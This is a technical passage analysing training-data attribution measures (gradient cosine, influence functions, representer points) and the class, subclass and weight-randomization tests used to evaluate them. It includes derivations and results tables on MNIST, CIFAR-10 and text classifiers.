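A correct estimate of influence can favor an example from another class, as with the handwritten 1s and 7s. Suppose a logistic regression gives a test photograph probabilities of 0.6 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0 for truck. Its predicted label is cat, so its residual is (−0.4, 0.4, 0). The training set contains a photograph labelled "truck" to which the model gives probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for truck, perhaps because someone mislabelled a dog. The residual for that photograph is (0, 0.9, −0.9). Its dot product with the test photograph's residual is 0.36, compared with 0.016 for a well-fitted training photograph of a cat with the residual (−0.02, 0.02, 0).

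If both training photographs are equally similar to the test photograph, the gradient dot product is more than 22 times as large for the "truck". This reflects a real effect of training, because each step on the "truck" lowers the score for dog on similar images, and dog is the main competitor of cat. But the "truck" would still baffle most users as an explanation of why the test photograph is a cat.

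Barshan and colleagues tested such estimates on 100 MNIST test images. For each one, they removed the top-ranked training image and retrained a logistic regression model, using the same random seed each time.

| Method that chose the removed image | Change in test loss | Change in the weights | Change in losses over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
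| Relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbor by pixels | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The influence function's top-ranked image had the largest average effect on the test loss, about twice that of the nearest neighbor. An outlier at the top of the list can therefore be a correct result, since the influence function is meant to find the images that most affect the test loss. But the standard errors of the changes in test loss are between 0.0023 and 0.0028, so the lead over relative influence could be due to chance. The image selected using relative influence had about 80% of the effect with a tenth of the change in the weights.

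The same few examples can also dominate when effects are measured rather than estimated. Wei and colleagues applied their further-training procedure to BERT on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. They left out each of 50 training sentences in turn and measured the effect on 100 test sentences, averaging over 100 random data orders. In almost all cases, the training sentences "outnumber the hits by three-to-one" (negative) and "a fresh infusion" (positive) had the largest effects. Nearly all the other effects were close to zero.

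This ranking didn't use gradient scores, so the same sentences can keep appearing in a list for reasons other than gradient length. Wei and colleagues infer that the two sentences were the most important of the 50 for learning to classify sentiment in general. But with only 50 candidates, the result doesn't show that two sentences would dominate the full training set.

Normalization can make a measure worse at estimating the effects of further training. In Wei and colleagues' comparisons, the gradient dot product generally matched these effects better than the gradient cosine did, although the cosine does far better on the identical class test. They note that the dot product follows from a first-order approximation of further training, while dividing by the gradients' lengths has no such theoretical basis. The match was closest after a little further training and weakened as training continued,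 and it was poor for all methods on CIFAR-10 and SST-2.

Normalization also removes information that helps find mislabelled examples. An example's influence on itself is $g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$, whose square root appears in the denominator of relative influence. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the MNIST training images by this self-influence and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabelled or ambiguous, including some 3s that look more like 8s.

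This defense covers accurate estimates of influence, but it does not excuse every result in the 2021 study. On a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, Wei and colleagues found that the most helpful training examples tended to have the test point's label and the most harmful ones the opposite label. A chance-level success rate on four of six neural networks is hard to reconcile with that tendency, unless a few outliers dominate the effects. Hanawa and colleagues did not retrain their networks without the top-ranked examples, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

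They recommend against the influence function, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product only for explanations that present similar training examples as support for a prediction. They list harmful examples, counterexamples and irregular examples as separate kinds of explanation, and say that different kinds require different measures.

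## Why gradient cosine passes the identical class test

In the 2021 study, the training example that gradient cosine ranked first belonged to the predicted class for 99.6% of test points, averaged over all models. All ten top-ranked examples belonged to the predicted class for an average of 96% of test points. These results are a large part of why Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine.

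Gradient cosine's nearly perfect score looks less impressive because it evidently doesn't require a model that has learned much. Logistic regression on CIFAR-10 classified only 35% of test photographs correctly, yet gradient cosine scored 100% on it, both for the top example and for the top ten. The cosine between raw pixels scored 26% on the same model. The formula for gradient cosine shows why it can score so well on a weak model.

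### The residual inside the gradient

Softmax regression is logistic regression with several classes. It computes a score $s_c = w_c^\top x$ for each class $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. The residual $r_c$ is the derivative of the loss $-\log p_y$ with respect to $s_c$, which equals $p_c-1$ for the label's class and $p_c$ for every other class. The weight $W_{cj}$ affects the loss only by multiplying the input value $x_j$ in the score $s_c$, so the gradient's entry for that weight is $r_c\,x_j$.

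The dot product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

$$g^\top g_i=\sum_{c,j} r_c\,x_j\;r_{i,c}\,x_{i,j}=(r^\top r_i)\,(x^\top x_i) .$$

The length of each gradient is $\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$ by the same argument. Dividing by the lengths gives the equation that Hanawa and colleagues use to explain the result:

$$\text{gradient cosine}=\cos(r,r_i)\;\cos(x,x_i) .$$

The second factor is just the cosine between raw inputs, so any advantage over that simple baseline comes from the residuals.

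A residual is negative at the example's own label and positive everywhere else. If the test point and the training example share the label $y$, the two negative entries meet and

$$r^\top r_i=(1-p_y)(1-p_{i,y})+\sum_{c\neq y}p_c\,p_{i,c} ,$$

which cannot be negative. If the labels differ, each negative entry meets a positive one, and the sum can fall below zero. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the gradient cosine is more likely to be positive for examples of the same class.

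A stronger statement also holds. Let $a=1-p_y$ be the probability that the model gives to classes other than the label. The positive entries of the residual add up to $a$, so its length is at most $\sqrt2\,a$. For equal labels the dot product is greater than $a\,a_i$, which makes the cosine greater than $\tfrac12$. For different labels, only classes that are neither example's label contribute positively. Let $q$ be the length of that part of the residual. The negative entry is at least as large as $q$, so the whole residual has a length of at least $\sqrt2\,q$, while the dot product is less than $q\,q_i$. The cosine is then less than $\tfrac12$. In short,

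$$\cos(r,r_i)>\tfrac12\ \text{ for equal labels},\qquad \cos(r,r_i)<\tfrac12\ \text{ for different labels}.$$

This is true whatever the weights are, so the residual cosine alone would score 100% on the identical class test with any softmax classifier.

The input factor can change this order, but not easily. Suppose that no input value is negative, as with pixel brightness or word counts. Then a training example with a different label can rank first only if its input has a higher cosine with the test input than any training input with the predicted label does. The raw-input cosine would also fail on that test point, so for softmax regression on such data, the gradient cosine never does worse on this test than the raw-input cosine.

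The residual cosine also contains some information besides the label. For the earlier test photograph, with probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, a training cat that the model slightly confuses with a dog has a residual cosine of 1, while one it slightly confuses with a truck has only 0.5. The second cat needs twice the input cosine to get the same score. This preference depends on which classes the model has learned to confuse, and it could improve the explanation. But the identical class test counts both cats as successes, so it doesn't measure this difference.

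### From softmax regression to deep networks

For the last layer of a neural network, the same equation holds with the last hidden representation in place of the input. That layer has only 160 of the roughly 12,000 weights in the small CIFAR-10 network, however. For the other weights, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the weights. The gradient is $J^\top r$, and the dot product becomes

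$$g^\top g_i=r^\top\,(J J_i^\top)\,r_i .$$

If $JJ_i^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the residuals separate out as before. This nearly holds in very wide random networks, where changing one class's score barely affects the others, but trained or narrow networks can depart from it.

Hanawa and colleagues therefore checked the small CIFAR-10 network directly. For each test photograph, they sampled one training photograph from the same class and one from a different class, then compared the distributions of the gradient cosine and the residual cosine. They conclude that the residual is essential here too. The 99% success rate on this network, which is only 72% accurate, fits this conclusion.

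### A classifier that has learned nothing

The residual cosine takes a simple form for the untrained classifier considered earlier, which gives each of $C$ classes a probability of about $1/C$:

$$\cos(r,r_i)=1\ \text{ for equal labels},\qquad \cos(r,r_i)=-\frac{1}{C-1}\ \text{ for different labels}.$$

With ten classes, the second value is $-1/9$. If all inputs have positive cosines with one another, the measure therefore passes for every test point before the model has learned anything.

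Gradient cosine would usually pass even if some input cosines were negative, as they can be after subtracting the average image from the data. An example with a different label can then score at most $1/9$, and only if its input points in exactly the opposite direction to the test input. A single training example with the right label and an input cosine above $1/9$ is enough to outscore all examples with different labels.

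This is a calculation, not an experimental finding. Hanawa and colleagues ran the class test on trained models, and their closest case to an untrained model is the logistic regression with 35% accuracy. A direct check would take little compute. It would involve keeping the labels that the trained network predicts, computing the gradient cosine with random weights, and counting the matches again. If the success rate stays near 100%, we can learn almost nothing about training from the original score.

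With only two classes, every residual is a multiple of $(-1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, so the residual cosine is exactly 1 or −1 with any weights. For logistic regression, the gradient cosine becomes the raw-input cosine, with its sign flipped for examples of the other class. The weights affect the ranking only by determining which label the model predicts. If the predicted label stayed fixed, a weight-randomization test would give a correlation of exactly 1, the worst possible result. The randomization experiments in the 2021 study could not show this because every dataset had at least four classes.

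### Looking up the label

The crude rule described earlier, which only looks up labels, passes the identical class test without using anything from the model beyond its prediction. As a formula, it is

$$R(z,z_i)=\mathbf{1}[y_i=\hat y]+u_i ,$$

where the first term is 1 if the training label equals the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The rule also scores 100% on the top-ten version as long as at least ten training examples have the label. With the raw-input cosine in place of the random number, it gives nearly the same top-ranked examples as the gradient cosine of an untrained classifier.

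A measure whose formula contains the training labels should therefore be compared with this rule's 100%, not with the 10% expected from a random ranking of ten classes, so a score of 99.6% is unimpressive.

Representer points use the labels even more explicitly. The score for the predicted class $c$ contains the factor $-r_{i,c}$, which is $1-p_{i,c}$ if example $i$ has label $c$ and $-p_{i,c}$ if it has another label. When the hidden representations come out of a ReLU, their dot products cannot be negative, so only examples with the predicted label can have a positive score, and the measure passes the identical class test almost automatically. It may still return the same few badly fitted examples for every test point with that predicted class, because those examples have the largest residuals.

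Using the labels does not guarantee a pass, since the gradient dot product uses them too and often fails because of a few very long gradients. Passing the class test also doesn't make a measure better at predicting the effects of retraining. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library with a benchmark for attribution methods, compared scores with the effects of leave-one-out retraining and of retraining on random halves of the data. In their summary, they rate the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine identically. Both measures do better than random in both comparisons for linear models, but only in the random-halves comparison for neural networks. These ratings are coarse, but they don't reflect the large gap between the two measures on the class test.

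### Measures without training labels

Representation similarity can't pass the test through this shortcut, because its formulas contain no labels. Still, the distance and the cosine between last-layer representations averaged 88% and 89% on the identical class test. The table gives success rates for the top example, then for all of the top ten.

| Measure | Labels in the formula | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | TREC |
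|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-input cosine | No | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.73 / 0.24 |
| Last-layer cosine | No | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| Gradient cosine | Yes | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Label lookup, by construction | Yes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The 78% on the small CIFAR-10 network is in some ways more informative than the gradient cosine's 99%. Raw pixels score only 29%, and random layers tend to preserve the similarities between inputs, so an untrained network would probably score no higher than the pixels. Most of the rise to 78% must come from training. A pass on MNIST is much less informative because raw pixels already reach 94%.

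A short argument explains why the last layer does well. Suppose the test point's score for the predicted class $\hat y$ is higher than its score for another class $k$ by a margin $m_k$. The network prefers $\hat y$ to $k$ for training example $i$ as well if

$$\lVert h-h_i\rVert<\frac{m_k}{\lVert w_{\hat y}-w_k\rVert} ,$$

where $w_{\hat y}$ and $w_k$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. If this holds for every other class, the network predicts the same label for both examples. The test also requires the training example's recorded label to agree with that prediction. Last-layer distance can therefore fail because the nearest training example is too far away, or because the network doesn't fit that example's label. Both are facts about the network.

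This fits the pattern in the table. The last-layer cosine is nearly perfect for the two most accurate image classifiers, where it beats the gradient cosine on the top-ten version. On the less accurate small CIFAR-10 network, its score on that version falls to 33%, while the gradient cosine stays at 92%. A measure's sensitivity to the quality of the network is useful for finding out what the network has learned, although it looks like a weakness when measures are judged only by success rate.

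A representation can reflect labels indirectly, because training adjusts the hidden layers to fit them. In a network that has memorized its training set, similar representations may partly result from that memorization. But this label information reaches the score only through the weights, so randomizing the weights removes it.

### A conflict with the randomization results

If the gradient cosine always favors the predicted label, its rankings from trained and random networks should agree to some extent. Scale the ranks from 0 to 1, and let a fraction $p$ of the training examples have the test point's label. If these examples occupy the top of both rankings, their average rank is $1-p/2$, and the average rank of the rest is $(1-p)/2$. The difference is always $\tfrac12$, so the two rankings have a covariance of $p(1-p)/4$ even if the order within each group is unrelated between them. Dividing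 by the variance of the ranks, $1/12$, gives the correlation of $3p(1-p)$ used earlier, or 0.27 for ten balanced classes. For logistic regression, the correlation should be higher, if anything, because the input cosine appears in the score whether or not the weights are random.

The reported correlations near zero therefore suggest that the random network's gradients were computed with its own predicted label. Hanawa and colleagues' description is unclear on this point, but the individual correlations behind the average could show which label was used. If each network's own prediction was used, then with ten classes the two labels should agree on about 10% of test points, which would have correlations near 0.27, and the other 90% should have correlations near −0.03. If the same label was used for both networks, nearly all the correlations should be around 0.27 or above.

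If separate labels are the explanation, gradient cosine's two best results have the same cause. It passes the identical class test because it favors the predicted label, and it passes the weight-randomization test because randomizing the weights changes that label. Neither result would then show that the order of examples within a class depends on training.

### Mislabelled training examples

The identical class test uses recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 10% of the training labels are wrong but the network still classifies the test photographs correctly. A measure that always finds a photograph of the right kind of object, regardless of its label, would score about 90%. The label-lookup rule would score 100%, even though about 10% of the photographs it returns would show the wrong kind of object.

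The gradient cosine behaves more like the lookup rule. Suppose a training photograph of a dog is mislabelled "cat", and the model gives it probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat. Its residual over cat and dog is $(-0.9, 0.9)$, and the residual of the earlier test photograph is $(-0.4, 0.4)$. The cosine between them is 1, the same as for a correctly labelled cat that the model fits well, because dividing by the length removes the information about how far the model's prediction is from the label. The dog could rank first, and the test would count it as a success. A real cat labelled "dog" has a residual cosine of −1 and ranks near the bottom of the list, however similar the pictures are.

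Dividing by length also makes gradient cosine useless for finding mislabelled examples by self-influence because, as Deng and colleagues point out, every example has a gradient cosine of exactly 1 with itself. On MNIST, most other methods in their benchmark detected flipped labels better than chance, and some were nearly perfect.

In an earlier version of their paper, Hanawa and colleagues counted this property in a method's favor. They included an identical instance test, which uses correctly classified training examples as test points and requires the method to rank each one as most relevant to itself. The gradient cosine scored 100% on every model, while the gradient dot product never exceeded 11%. They acknowledge that cosine and distance measures pass this test trivially.

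### Wrong predictions

Because the class test uses the predicted label, a measure passes on a misclassified input by returning a training example from the class the model wrongly predicted. This choice of label is reasonable. If a model classifies a ship as an airplane, the training examples that explain the mistake may well be airplanes, and Hanawa and colleagues argue in the earlier version that the relevant examples for a wrong prediction are those that misled the model. But a measure that favors the predicted label will return an airplane whether or not that particular photograph contributed to the mistake.

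For about 65% of test photographs in the CIFAR-10 logistic regression, the top-ranked example therefore has the label that the model wrongly predicted. The examples would seem to support every prediction, so a user couldn't tell from them which predictions to doubt.

The measures can differ when the network misclassifies a headline. In AGNews, the network assigned "IBM to hire even more new workers" to Business, although its recorded class is Sci/Tech. Gradient cosine returned a Business headline about IBM's third quarter, which makes the prediction look sensible. All-layer distance returned a Sci/Tech headline about a Microsoft settlement, which matches the recorded class but fails the test.

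The other headline, "Tougher rules won't soften Law's game", belongs to Sports, but the network predicted Sci/Tech. Last-layer distance and last-layer cosine both returned a Sports headline about the Devil Rays, a baseball team, being stuck in Florida before a game. This also counts as a failure, though it would give an attentive user a reason to distrust the prediction. Reporting success rates separately for correct and incorrect predictions would show how often such mismatches expose mistakes, at least for representation similarity; two headlines are too few to tell. For the gradient cosine there would be little to compare, because on this network its ten top-ranked headlines all have the predicted label for practically every test headline.

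## The identical subclass test with randomly merged classes

The identical subclass test removes most of the advantage that gradient cosine gets from the label. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged each dataset's original classes into two labels, A and B, and trained models on those labels. On CIFAR-10, label A might cover airplanes, cats, frogs, horses and trucks. A measure then passes on a cat photograph only if the training photograph it ranks highest also shows a cat. The test excludes examples that the model mislabels, because no class under the wrong label could match the example's original class.

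### How much the label still helps

With only two labels, the residual cosine scores cats, frogs and trucks equally, so it can't distinguish the cats from the others. When Hanawa and colleagues ranked examples by the residual cosine alone, the success rate was around chance.

Knowing the label is still worth something, though. A blind choice within the right label succeeds 20% of the time for ten classes split five and five, and uneven splits give the same rate. If the label of class $s$ covers $k_s$ of $C$ equally common classes, the blind choice succeeds on that class with probability $1/k_s$, and its overall success rate is

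$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{k_s}=\frac{2}{C} .$$

The $k$ classes under one label contribute $k\cdot\frac1k=1$ to the sum, so the two labels always give a sum of 2. AGNews and Vehicle have four classes each, so their rate is $\frac24=50\%$.

For logistic regression with two labels, gradient cosine reduces to the cosine between raw inputs, and the weights affect it only through the predicted label. Because the test includes only correct predictions, the weights determine which test points are included but don't affect the ranking. Gradient cosine still scores 98% on MNIST and 96% on Segment with logistic regression.

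### Gradient cosine and all-layer cosine

Gradient cosine has the highest average success rate of the fourteen measures, 0.753 across all thirteen models. All-layer cosine is second with 0.738, but its average covers only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On those seven networks, gradient cosine averages 0.72, lower than all-layer cosine.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment |
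|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice within the right label | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Raw input, distance | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Raw input, cosine | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
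| All layers, cosine | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The first row is the $2/C$ baseline, which assumes equally common classes.

Hanawa and colleagues write that gradient cosine performed best in most of their class and subclass tests. On the subclass test, it is the best of the fourteen measures for only five of the thirteen models, and four of those are logistic regressions, where gradient cosine doesn't use the weights.

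On CIFAR-10, it falls from 99% in the ordinary class test to 43% on the small network and 54% on MobileNetV2. All-layer cosine does better on both, with 50% and 71%. It failed the weight-randomization test because of its results on other datasets, but its correlations on these two networks were close to zero, so its higher scores here aren't due to insensitivity to the weights.

The 43% looks weaker next to the 39% that gradient cosine scores with logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where it doesn't use the weights. The two figures come from different test photographs, because each model classifies different ones correctly. Still, the gradients of a network that is 84% accurate on the merged labels seem to improve little on a search for similar pixels within the right label.

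The dot products also fail this test because, as in the class test, a few long vectors dominate the rankings. Gradient dot product scores 20% on MobileNetV2, no better than a random choice within the label. Normalization helps less than it did in the class test. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the cosine version of the Fisher kernel scores 37%, down from 93% in the class test.

### Raw pixels as a baseline

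On MNIST, the distance between raw pixels identifies the right digit for 93% of test images, compared with 89% for the distance between last-layer representations. A measure that doesn't use the model can therefore pass the test, and even score higher than one that does. Averaged over the seven networks, raw-input cosine and last-layer cosine score almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.63.

The identical subclass test checks plausibility. The nearest image by pixels may well be a convincing example of the same digit, but it isn't evidence about the model. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a similar problem for diffusion models, which generate images. For one generated picture of skateboarding, every attribution method returned skateboarding scenes from the training data. These methods included encoders that rank images by visual similarity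 and use no information from the diffusion model. The encoders did relatively poorly on a counterfactual test, which measures the effect of removing the selected training images.

A subclass test score is thus hard to interpret without the raw-input score for comparison. On MNIST and Segment, raw inputs leave almost no room for improvement. CIFAR-10 is more informative because raw pixels reach at most 31%.

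### When all ten must match

An appendix to the 2021 study applies a stricter version, in which all ten top-ranked examples must come from the test point's original class.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | TREC | AGNews | Vehicle | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input, distance | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
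| All layers, cosine | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

Gradient cosine passes this version of the test for 1% of test photographs on the small CIFAR-10 network and 6% on MobileNetV2. It passed the top-ten class test for 92% on both networks. A user who asked for ten supporting photographs of a cat would almost always get at least one picture of something else.

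The top-ten version is strict, since a list with nine cats and one frog counts the same as a list with no cats. If each of the ten examples matched independently with probability 0.43, all ten would match in about 2 of every 10,000 lists. The actual rate of 1% is much higher, so the successes must cluster on certain test photographs. The average share of matching examples in the top ten would be a better measure of the quality of the lists.

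Gradient dot product's 39% on Vehicle, compared with 16% for gradient cosine, is probably an artifact. Suppose a measure returns the same ten outliers for every test point labelled A, and all ten belong to one original class. The measure then passes the test for every point in that class. If the same happens for label B, its success rate is $2/C$, or 50% with four classes, even though its lists depend only on the test point's label.

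### Whether the models represent the subclasses

The test assumes that a model trained only on the labels A and B still encodes cats differently from frogs. Bareeva and colleagues write in their toolkit's metrics documentation that the model is assumed to develop separate mechanisms for the different subgroups. Hanawa and colleagues support this assumption with two-dimensional plots of the all-layer representations. They see fairly clear clusters for MNIST and TREC but only "vague clusters" for CIFAR-10 and AGNews. They acknowledge that the models may not capture the subclasses perfectly.

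These plots are weak evidence because the all-layer representation includes the early layers, which stay close to the input. Handwritten digits cluster by raw pixels alone, so a plot that includes the early layers could show clusters even if the last layer had lost them. For CIFAR-10, Hanawa and colleagues also don't specify whether they pretrained the networks on the merged labels. If they used the original ten labels, the networks would have learned the subclasses explicitly.

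The last layer is the most likely place for subclass information to disappear. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse, which can happen when training continues after the network fits every training label. The last-layer representations of training examples with the same label then shrink toward a single point. One measure of this is

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{m}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big) ,$$

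where $m$ is the number of training labels, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the representations within labels, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance between the label averages, and $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. Collapse means that $\mathrm{NC}_1$ approaches zero. If it were complete, all training examples labelled A would be equally close to a test point, and last-layer distance would score $2/C$.

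Incomplete collapse need not affect the ranking at all. Write the representations of a test point and a training example with the same label as $h=\mu+\epsilon u$ and $h_i=\mu+\epsilon u_i$, where $\mu$ is the label's average. Their distance is

$$\lVert h-h_i\rVert=\epsilon\,\lVert u-u_i\rVert .$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ goes to zero, but the order of the distances stays the same. The tiny differences that remain may still separate cats from frogs.

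Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found that some networks still represent the original classes differently after training on merged labels. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until its last layer collapsed by the usual measures. They then split each label's representations into two clusters without using the original classes, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer to predict the clusters. Once they matched clusters to classes, the classifier was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test set, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The differences between the merged classes were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

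Yang and colleagues found the fine structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design without skip connections. The strength of the structure also depended on the learning rate and weight decay. Like VGG, the small network in the 2021 study is a plain stack of convolutional layers.

Neural collapse may also be rare in ordinary training. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked $\mathrm{NC}_1$ for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and for BERT on two text datasets. It found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps, and $\mathrm{NC}_1$ did not approach zero even after more than three times that many steps.

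The 2021 results suggest that the last layers lost some subclass information, or at least that distances no longer reflected it. Last-layer cosine does not use labels, so merging them can affect its ranking only by changing what the network learns. On MobileNetV2, its success rate fell from 100% in the class test to 32% in the subclass test, barely above the 29% for raw pixels. All-layer cosine still reached 71% on the same network, so the earlier layers distinguish many subclasses.

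It is unclear why MobileNetV2 did so much worse than Yang and colleagues' ResNet-18. One possible reason is that Yang and colleagues put two very different classes under each label, whereas Hanawa and colleagues divided ten classes between only two labels. If each label gets five classes, cat and dog share a label, or automobile and truck do, in about two thirds of all possible splits. When cats and dogs share a label, the network may not learn to distinguish them because the training task doesn't require it.

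### Random and natural groupings

Hanawa and colleagues merged classes at random so that the results would not depend on a particular taxonomy. Merging them into "animal" and "vehicle" would have favored measures suited to that division. Random merging avoids this problem only on average over many splits, because any single split is itself a particular grouping, which may or may not put cats and dogs together.

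They also address the objection that a frog could be acceptable evidence that a cat is an animal because, for instance, both have eyes. They reply that not every user will have the same taxonomy in mind, so only an example from the same subclass convinces everyone. This argument concerns natural categories, but the experiment uses random ones. If label A means "airplane, cat, frog, horse or truck", no sensible taxonomy connects a cat to a truck, so the mismatch is easier to call an error.

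Random merging also makes the model more likely to represent the subclasses. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on 13 natural categories of ImageNet photographs, each made up of four original classes, and then clustered the representations within each category. The clusters matched the original classes poorly. When they shuffled the original classes among the 13 labels at random, the match improved greatly for both a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. They suggest that when the classes under a label look little alike, it may be simplest for the network to learn separate features for each, whereas with natural categories it can rely on features that the classes share.

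Yang and colleagues found the same difference on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 natural categories. A ResNet-18 trained on those categories mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from the two-wheelers. The subclasses were much better separated after random merging. A method that scores well with random merging may therefore not score as well with natural labels.

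Testing with natural groupings is closer to how people would use these methods. Nguyen and Kornblith describe a chest X-ray dataset in which clustering revealed that many patients labelled with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, a treatment for it. A model that merely detects the drain is useless for diagnosis. If a measure retrieved training images with drains for a test image with a drain, it could help a doctor notice this problem. Testing whether a measure can do so requires subclasses that occur within real labels.

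The quanda toolkit allows both kinds of grouping. In one example, Bareeva and colleagues merged all the cat breeds in Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into one class and all the dog breeds into another. An attribution measure passes on a test image of a Persian cat if the training image it ranks highest is also a Persian. But their network was a ResNet-18 already pretrained on ImageNet, whose labels include individual breeds, so it may have learned to separate Persians from other cats before it trained on the merged classes. A fairer test of natural grouping would start from random weights or from pretraining without breed labels.

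### When the model treats the subclasses alike

Hanawa and colleagues concede that any explanation will fail the test if the model ignores the subclasses. This is true of measures that depend only on what the model represents, and for them failure is the correct result. If the last layer encodes cats and frogs identically, a measure that faithfully reflects that layer has no basis for preferring a cat. A measure based on the raw pixels or the early layers might still return a cat. That may please the user, but it hides that the model no longer distinguishes the two animals when it makes its decision.

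Some training methods produce such models. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) studied supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of examples with the same label together and pushes others apart. Gradient descent learned subclass features early in training and later unlearned them. The same measure could therefore pass the test on an early checkpoint and fail it on the final one because the model had changed.

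A similarity measure can fail this test because the measure is bad or because the model doesn't distinguish the original classes. One way to tell which is to train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to predict the original classes from a frozen layer. If the probe does no better than the merged label alone allows, a similarity measure computed on that layer is probably not the cause of the failure. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains the information, but distances may still not reflect it because other differences between the examples are larger. Nguyen and Kornblith found that the layers with the best probe accuracy did not always have the best clusters.

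A probe shows what the model represents, but not which training examples its prediction depends on. To test that dependence, one could retrain the model once without the cats in label A and once without the frogs, removing equal numbers each time. Testing every original class this way takes one training run per class, or ten for CIFAR-10, plus repeats to average out noise. If the model's confidence on test photographs of cats falls much more without the cats than without the frogs, an influence measure that keeps ranking frogs first is probably wrong. If the two drops are about equal, a frog ranked first may correctly reflect what the model depends on, even though it may be a poor illustration for the user.

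## The checks in later comparisons and software

Hanawa and colleagues recommended gradient cosine based on the combined results of three tests. Later comparisons have mostly separated these tests. One group ran only the weight-randomization test, another ran only the two class tests, and the quanda toolkit implements all three but puts them in different categories.

### Similarity against influence on text classifiers

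Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the weight-randomization test on BERT, but neither of the class tests. They mainly wanted to know whether influence functions are worth the computation. With gradients from BERT's top five layers, scoring the training set for one test sentence took about five minutes on a 2015 graphics card, or six days for the 1,821 test sentences in SST. Last-layer similarity took about 0.2 seconds for all of them. Restricting the influence function to the last linear layer cut the time to under 0.01 seconds per sentence and hardly changed the ranking. Leaving out the Hessian also made little difference.

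For their main comparison, they ran on both tasks the retraining experiment described earlier, removing the top 50 or the top 500 training examples. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the originally predicted class.

| Measure | SST, 50 removed | SST, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 |
| Last layer, distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 |
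| Last layer, cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.059 | 0.513 | 0.106 | 0.273 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 |

A similarity measure has the largest effect in two of the four columns, so these methods are competitive even though they need little compute. They fall behind on MNLI with 500 examples removed, where the gradient dot product does best, although Hanawa and colleagues advise against it. The random control is weak, however. A measure that favors the predicted label selects mostly examples with that label, and removing them should by itself lower the probability of that class. Removing 500 random examples with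 the predicted label would show how much of the drop comes from the changed class balance.

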